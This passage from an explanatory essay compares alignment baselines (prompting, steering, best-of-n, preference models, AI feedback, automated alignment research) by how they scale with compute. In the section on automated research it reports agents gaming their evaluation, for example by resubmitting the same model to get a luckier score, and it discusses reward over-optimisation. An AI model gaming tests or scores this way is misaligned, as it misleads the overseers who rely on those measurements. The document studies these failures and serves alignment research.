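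The rule seems sensible as a condition for using a method, but not for studying it. A company that needs a behaviour next month should use whatever works best now. A researcher whose method loses to a prompt should give readers a reason to expect it to improve, and the best reason is that its performance is still rising with scale. Just claiming that the method will scale isn't enough, because then no baseline could count against any method.

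### A fairer comparison

AxBench favoured prompting in some ways and its rivals in others, so correcting only one imbalance could make the comparison worse.

| Feature of the comparison | Which side it helped | A fairer arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Developers had trained the models to follow instructions | Prompting | Test a base model as well, and report both results |
| The researchers tuned steering methods on detection | Prompting | Tune every method on the steering score |
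| Each vector got its own strength after trial answers, while each prompt was a first draft | Steering | Allow the same number of trial answers for improving the prompt |
| Trained methods learned from 144 examples per concept | Trained methods | Let a prompt optimiser use the same examples |
| Users never worked against the instruction | Prompting | Add users who try to override it |
| The study reported one level of effort | Unknown | Report scores at several budgets of compute and human time |

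A fair test should also fix each method's settings before the final round. According to *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026), earlier benchmarks did not directly test whether steering stays reliable without being retuned for each situation. The same standard should apply to prompts. If a developer may rewrite the prompt after it fails on a new kind of request, the steering team should be allowed to adjust its vector too.

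The judge's scores may also contain errors. Jørgensen and Hansen found several answers that clearly contained the concept but received a concept score of 0. In a small trial, Danish students tended to give some scores more generously than the judge did, though there was no clear evidence that the judge favoured one method over another. Errors like these could matter for the closest results, such as the 0.003-point gap between LoReFT and prompting on the 2B model, but they could hardly account for the gap between 0.165 and 0.894.

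## Which alignment baselines improve when compute is added?

AxBench tested each method at a single level of effort, so we can't tell from its scores which method would gain most from more compute. For several other alignment baselines, researchers have measured how performance changes with the number of answers a model writes, its size or the amount of data. More compute usually helps for a while, but how long depends on something that people supply, such as comparisons between answers or a good benchmark.

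| Baseline | What compute can buy | What people must supply | Measured trend | Where it levels off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt | Nothing, once the text exists | The text | None with compute; the benefit can grow or shrink with a new model | At once |
| Worked examples in the prompt | Longer prompts, and trials of different examples | Good examples | Better first replies, worse follow-ups | After 10 to 30 examples |
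| Optimised prompt | More candidates and tests | Tasks and a metric | Rises, then flattens | Often within a few thousand rollouts |
| Linear probe (a simple classifier that reads a model's activations) | More texts to learn from | Labels | Unknown | Unknown |
| Steering vector | More training, and trials of different strengths | Examples of the concept and a way to score answers | Unknown | Unknown |
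| Best-of-n sampling | More answers to choose from | Comparisons that train the scorer | True quality rises, then can fall | Later with a larger scorer or more comparisons |
| Supervised fine-tuning | More training, and sometimes generated examples | Good examples, or a way to select them | Rose up to 4,000 examples in one study | Unknown |
| Training on human preferences | Larger preference models, more answers per request | Comparisons | Diminishing returns | Early for more answers per request |
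| Training on AI feedback | More comparisons, a stronger judge | Written principles | Unknown; AI labels matched human ones on some tasks | Unknown |
| Automated alignment research | More methods tried | Benchmarks and rules | The best score rose on all ten failures in one study | Unknown beyond runs of 48 hours |

Researchers may have measured some of the trends marked as unknown. Some other rows show a trend with the amount of data, because that is what the researchers varied. More data counts as scaling with compute only if a program can produce it.

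### Worked examples in the prompt

One way to spend more compute on a prompt is to add worked examples, because the model then has more text to process. Han (2023) tested this in *In-Context Alignment* with the 13-billion-weight base version of Llama-2. For each request, a program retrieved about nine similar requests with good answers and put them in the prompt. GPT-4 then compared the replies with those of an older OpenAI model. The base model won 11.4% of the comparisons without examples and 78.4% with them. Meta's chat version of the model, trained on a large amount of human feedback, won 84.1%.

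Random examples reached 62.9%, so about three quarters of the gain didn't depend on finding similar requests. But the nine examples came from a pool of 9,716 with answers written by ChatGPT, so the method relied on much more data than any one prompt contained.

Adding many more examples to a prompt doesn't help much. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested two base models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with increasing numbers of high-quality examples. The quality of the first reply stopped improving after 10 to 30 examples. Replies to a follow-up question got worse, probably because the examples showed only single exchanges. Extending the study's three standard examples to two exchanges each raised Llama's score for follow-ups from 5.31 to 6.44 out of 10.

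Searching for a good example worked better than adding random ones. Testing 100 candidates and adding the best to the standard three raised Llama's first-reply score from 6.95 to 7.61. However, the example was chosen on the same benchmark used to report that score, so some of the gain may be luck. On a second benchmark, the example chosen for Llama improved its score, but the one chosen for Mistral slightly lowered Mistral's.

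Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on the same kind of examples. For Mistral's first replies, fine-tuning and prompting did equally well with up to 50 examples, and fine-tuning did better with more. For Llama's, prompting was better with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 to match prompting's best result. Fine-tuning was clearly better for follow-ups with both models.

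A larger training set isn't always necessary. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), fine-tuning on 700 selected examples made reasoning models about as safe as fine-tuning on the full set of 40,000.

### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling uses compute to improve answers without changing the model's weights. The model writes n answers to a request, a preference model (often called a reward model in this role) scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. The rejection sampling that made Anthropic's models hard to attack was a version of this with n = 16.

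The KL divergence between the selected answers and the model's ordinary ones measures how strong the selection is. Imagine ranking every answer the model might write by its score, and let u be the share of answers that score lower than a given one. For an ordinary answer, u is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n, the density of u is n·uⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 answers must all score lower. The divergence is therefore

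∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

This is about 1.8 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for n = 16 and 3.2 for n = 64, so four times as many answers add only about 1.3 nats. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound and not always the exact value. For example, if a model always writes the same answer, choosing among n copies changes nothing, so the true divergence is 0.

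### When the score rises and quality falls

A reward model only approximates what people want, so selecting answers more aggressively by its score can eventually favour answers that it wrongly scores highly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights to compare 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these comparisons, used them to select answers, and checked the selected answers with the gold model.

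As n grew, the gold score first rose and then fell. It followed the formula

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = α/(2β). The researchers chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Here is the formula with the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25:

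| n | KL divergence (nats) | True quality R |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 |

The peak is at n ≈ 148. Going from 64 answers to 60,000 would use almost a thousand times as much compute and lose a third of the improvement.

Ordinary noise in the reward model wouldn't explain this decline. Suppose its score is the true quality X plus an independent error Z, and both follow normal distributions with a mean of zero. The expected true quality of an answer with score s is then

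s · Var(X) / [Var(X) + Var(Z)].

Selecting for a higher s would still raise true quality, though by less than s rises. But the gold score fell, so the reward models must have had a worse kind of error, such as overrating certain unusual answers.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using a larger model to write the answers gave a higher starting score but a smaller gain from selection, and the score peaked at almost the same divergence, so this didn't solve the problem.

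Gao and colleagues found over-optimisation with reinforcement learning too, although only at a larger divergence. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports over-optimisation even in methods that train a model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

### How many comparisons the extra answers need

A newer study links the useful amount of selection to the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, imagine a large set of possible answers whose true quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. An annotator makes M comparisons, and each answer has a probability p of being relevant to a new request. If K is the limit on the KL divergence, they prove that no method can improve average quality by more than

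σ √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The second term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant. The others are no better than a random choice, as far as anyone can tell from the data. The best of a group of normally distributed values also grows very slowly as the group gets larger.

For example, let p = 1%. With 10,000 comparisons, the second term is ln 201 ≈ 5.3, so increasing the divergence beyond 5.3 nats, or n beyond roughly 550, doesn't raise the limit. With 100,000 comparisons, the corresponding n is about 5,400. The useful number of answers grows roughly tenfold, but the limit on quality rises only from 3.3σ to 3.9σ.

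To test the theory, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion weights in place of the annotator. They trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, tried values of n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest true quality each model reached. This peak quality followed √(ln M) closely. With the smallest reward model, ln M fitted almost equally well, so the exact law is uncertain, but growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse. The pattern also held when random noise changed about a third of the labels.

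Both studies of over-optimisation used a gold model in place of human judges, whose mistakes may be less regular than a model's. The gold model also gave the true quality at every n, so the peak could be found directly. A team without a gold model has to pay for human judgements to find out when to stop.

Better selection rules might make stopping less important. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, study win rate, or how often an answer beats another, instead of average quality. In their setting, ordinary best-of-n can still exploit the reward model's errors, but they prove that their variant can't.

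### Preference models against imitation

Best-of-n can only be as good as its scorer, so it matters whether preference models improve with compute. Askell and colleagues studied this in the 2021 paper that contains the 14 invented conversations, comparing two ways to fine-tune models across the same range of sizes.

With imitation learning, a model learned to produce good answers. With preference modelling, it learned to give a good answer a higher score than a bad one, by minimising

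L = ln(1 + e^(r_bad − r_good)),

where r_good and r_bad are the two scores. If the scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. If the good answer leads by 2, it falls to 0.13.

Preference modelling did much better when quality was a matter of degree, as with summaries of articles. Its advantage often grew with model size. On tasks with only right and wrong answers, such as whether a program passes its tests, the two methods performed about equally.

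The likely reason for preference modelling's growing advantage over imitation is that imitation wastes information about degrees of quality. A researcher must either discard all but the best examples or train the model to imitate mediocre ones. Preference modelling can learn from the difference between a poor summary and a mediocre one. However, the evidence that this advantage grows is limited to three tasks with ranked answers.

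The programming test also gave an early sign of over-optimisation. The researchers had a model write up to 100 programs for a task, then tested the one that a preference model scored highest. With some preference models, that program was less likely to work as the number of programs increased.

Askell and colleagues reduced the need for new comparisons by adding a stage of training. They first trained preference models on millions of pairs from public sources, such as votes on Stack Exchange and reverted vandalism on Wikipedia. These models then learned more from 500 or 5,000 task-specific comparisons than models that skipped the added stage, and the benefit seemed to grow with model size. People had already done the work behind the public data for other reasons.

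Later evidence on size is mixed. In *Cheems* (2025), a study of Chinese reward models, accuracy rose as models grew from 0.5 to 72 billion weights. *WorldPM* (2025) trained models of up to 72 billion weights on 15 million preference pairs from public forums. The models got steadily better at recognising deceptive answers, and the larger ones improved on factual questions, but they showed no trend on subjective preferences. *RM-R1* (2025) notes that in two families of ordinary reward models, the smaller version beat the larger one. In its own tests, however, reward models that reason before judging improved with size.

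A better reward model doesn't necessarily make the model that learns from it much better. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) found that in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), sampling more answers per request helped at first but soon stopped helping, and larger reward models brought only modest gains. Overall, extra compute helped less than it does in initial training. More data can even lower performance, as *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found when a larger share of newly collected requests was added, apparently because few of them were good.

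### From written principles to training data

Training on AI feedback replaces many human comparisons with a language model's judgements. The best-known version is *Constitutional AI* (2022), in which Anthropic trained an assistant to be harmless without human labels of harmful answers. People wrote only a short list of principles, the "constitution". *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes two stages in this training.

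In the first, a model trained only to be helpful answers a request, criticises its answer using the principles, and revises it. Suppose a patient asks whether to double a dose of painkillers, and one principle is to avoid encouraging dangerous self-medication. The model might first say yes, then criticise that answer as dangerous and revise it to tell the patient to ask a pharmacist. The model then learns from the revised answers.

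In the second stage, the model writes two answers to each request, and an AI judge chooses the one that fits a principle better. A preference model learns from these choices, and its scores are the reward for reinforcement learning.

More compute can produce more requests, answers and judgements. With 10,000 requests, four pairs of answers for each and ten principles, a judge could make 400,000 comparisons without anyone adding to the list of principles. But the principles may conflict. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) points out that one answer can be both more helpful and more harmful than another. More comparisons will reveal such conflicts but can't determine which principle should take priority.

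More judgements also can't remove a bias in the judge. Suppose people would prefer the more cautious of two answers 60% of the time, but the AI judge prefers it 70% of the time. Increasing the number of independent judgements from 100 to 10,000 cuts the standard error of the estimate of the judge's preference from 4.6 percentage points to 0.46, but the estimate converges on 70%, 10 points away from what people want. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) makes the related point that training on AI feedback will instil flawed principles consistently and efficiently.

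Even so, AI labels can be good substitutes for human ones. Crowdworkers preferred Anthropic's assistant to ones trained on earlier human labels of harm. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, later work suggests that AI feedback can match human feedback on summaries and dialogue at much lower cost. These results don't show how performance changes as the number of AI labels grows.

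The principles are a kind of hand-written prompt for the judge, and mostly state goals. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) observes that they are specific enough to encode some of their designers' preferences, and discusses having a representative outside body choose them instead. The principles may not need much detail. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) found that a single instruction to do what is best for humanity was only slightly less effective at discouraging particular bad traits than principles aimed at those traits. With the single instruction, the preference model must rely more on what the judge learned in training about what is good for people, which a developer can't check by reading the instruction.

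AI feedback combines a fixed prompt with a method that can use more compute. Writing "be honest about uncertainty" may take the same amount of work in a system prompt as in a constitution, but only the constitution can be used to generate more training data.

### Automated alignment research

A program can also search for the training method itself. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 search for training methods to mitigate ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and revealing private information. Each failure had its own small target model, with about 2 to 7 billion weights.

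Five agents worked on a failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a method, and wrote it up before seeing its score. After a monitor approved the code, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program then tested the model and posted the result for all five agents to use.

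The test covered three to five benchmarks per failure. For each, the program calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

(score − original score) / (1 − original score).

The study then took the geometric mean of the improvements across benchmarks. A method that achieved 90% of the possible improvement on one benchmark and 10% on another would get √(0.9 × 0.1) = 30%, whereas an ordinary average would give 50%. If the score on any benchmark didn't improve, the total was zero, so agents couldn't do well by concentrating on one test. The study also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

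The best score rose over time for all ten failures. Some of this rise may come from picking the highest of many noisy scores. The best of 150 equally good methods would score about 2.6 standard errors too high if their errors were independent. But the improvement was not just luck, because the top method for each failure also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods also generally worked in simulated conversations designed to provoke the failure, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

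For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours to work on each idea, which the study's team then implemented. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while the humans closed 20%.

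Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't test their ideas and revise them. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, while the humans had about four ideas per failure. Researchers at leading companies might have done better with more time and resources. The result shows that many tested attempts can beat a few untested ones, as Sutton would expect of search, but it doesn't show that the agents have better ideas.

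A second experiment compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The results were similar. The agents in both groups had read the same human research, so this doesn't show that they could do without human knowledge. Their methods mostly followed the existing literature. On sycophancy, for example, 98% used variations of one known approach.

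People still had to define the failures, check the benchmarks and set the rules. The choice of benchmarks was especially important because methods that agents developed on only one benchmark didn't generalise well. The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, they resubmitted the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, which used compute without improving the model.

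In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version's alignment score reached 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. Sonnet 5 had been optimising this same score, which covered only the ten failures.

Similarly, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreaks with little human help. But all of these results depend on being able to measure the failure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research involves vague tasks whose results are hard to check. Automated researchers could then make systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, and developers would wrongly believe they had succeeded. More compute could make this worse by producing more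 convincing but mistaken research.

### A test with three slopes

A team can find out how its own baselines respond to compute, human work and a new model by changing one at a time. With S(c, h, m) as the score for compute c, human hours h and model m, the test has three parts:

1. Keep h and m fixed, raise c, and divide the change in score by the number of doublings.
2. Keep c and m fixed, raise h, and do the same.
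3. Keep c and h fixed, change the model to m′, and calculate the change in gain, G(m′) − G(m), where G is the improvement over using no method.

Suppose the hospital wants an assistant that admits uncertainty to patients instead of guessing. Without an alignment method, 60% of the old model's replies are acceptable and 75% of the new one's. One employee spends four hours writing a prompt, and another spends four hours comparing pairs of replies to adapt an existing preference model for best-of-n. Staff then judge 1,000 replies from each condition without knowing how they were produced. The numbers are invented.

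| | Prompt | Best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point: old model, 4 hours | 72% | 68% (n = 4) |
| 16 times the compute | 72% | 75.5% (n = 64) |
| 8 hours of human work | 75% | 69% (n = 4) |
| New model, nothing else changed | 80% | 81% (n = 4) |
| **Compute slope** | 0 points per doubling | +1.9 points per doubling |
| **Human slope** | +3 points per doubling | +1 point per doubling |
| **Model slope** | −7 points (gain falls from 12 to 5) | −2 points (gain falls from 8 to 6) |

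The prompt starts out better and improves more with human work, but only best-of-n improves with added compute. Neither is portable by the strict definition, since both gains shrink with the new model, but the new model also leaves fewer failures to correct. The prompt's share of corrected failures falls from 30% (12/40) to 20% (5/25), while best-of-n's rises from 20% (8/40) to 24% (6/25). A team should report both the gain and the share of failures corrected.

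Some of these differences are too small to trust. With 1,000 replies per condition, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 2 percentage points if the samples are independent. The 7.5-point gain from compute is therefore fairly secure, but the gains of 3 points and 1 point from extra human work could be due to chance. Using the same requests in every condition would usually reduce the standard error.

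The count of human hours should include the work behind the borrowed preference model, or at least note where the model came from. The final judgements must come from people or another independent source, because the preference model's own score would keep rising even if the replies got worse. The slope between n = 4 and n = 64 may not continue at higher n, so the hospital should have staff judge replies at a few values between 64 and 1,000 before generating 1,000 answers per patient.
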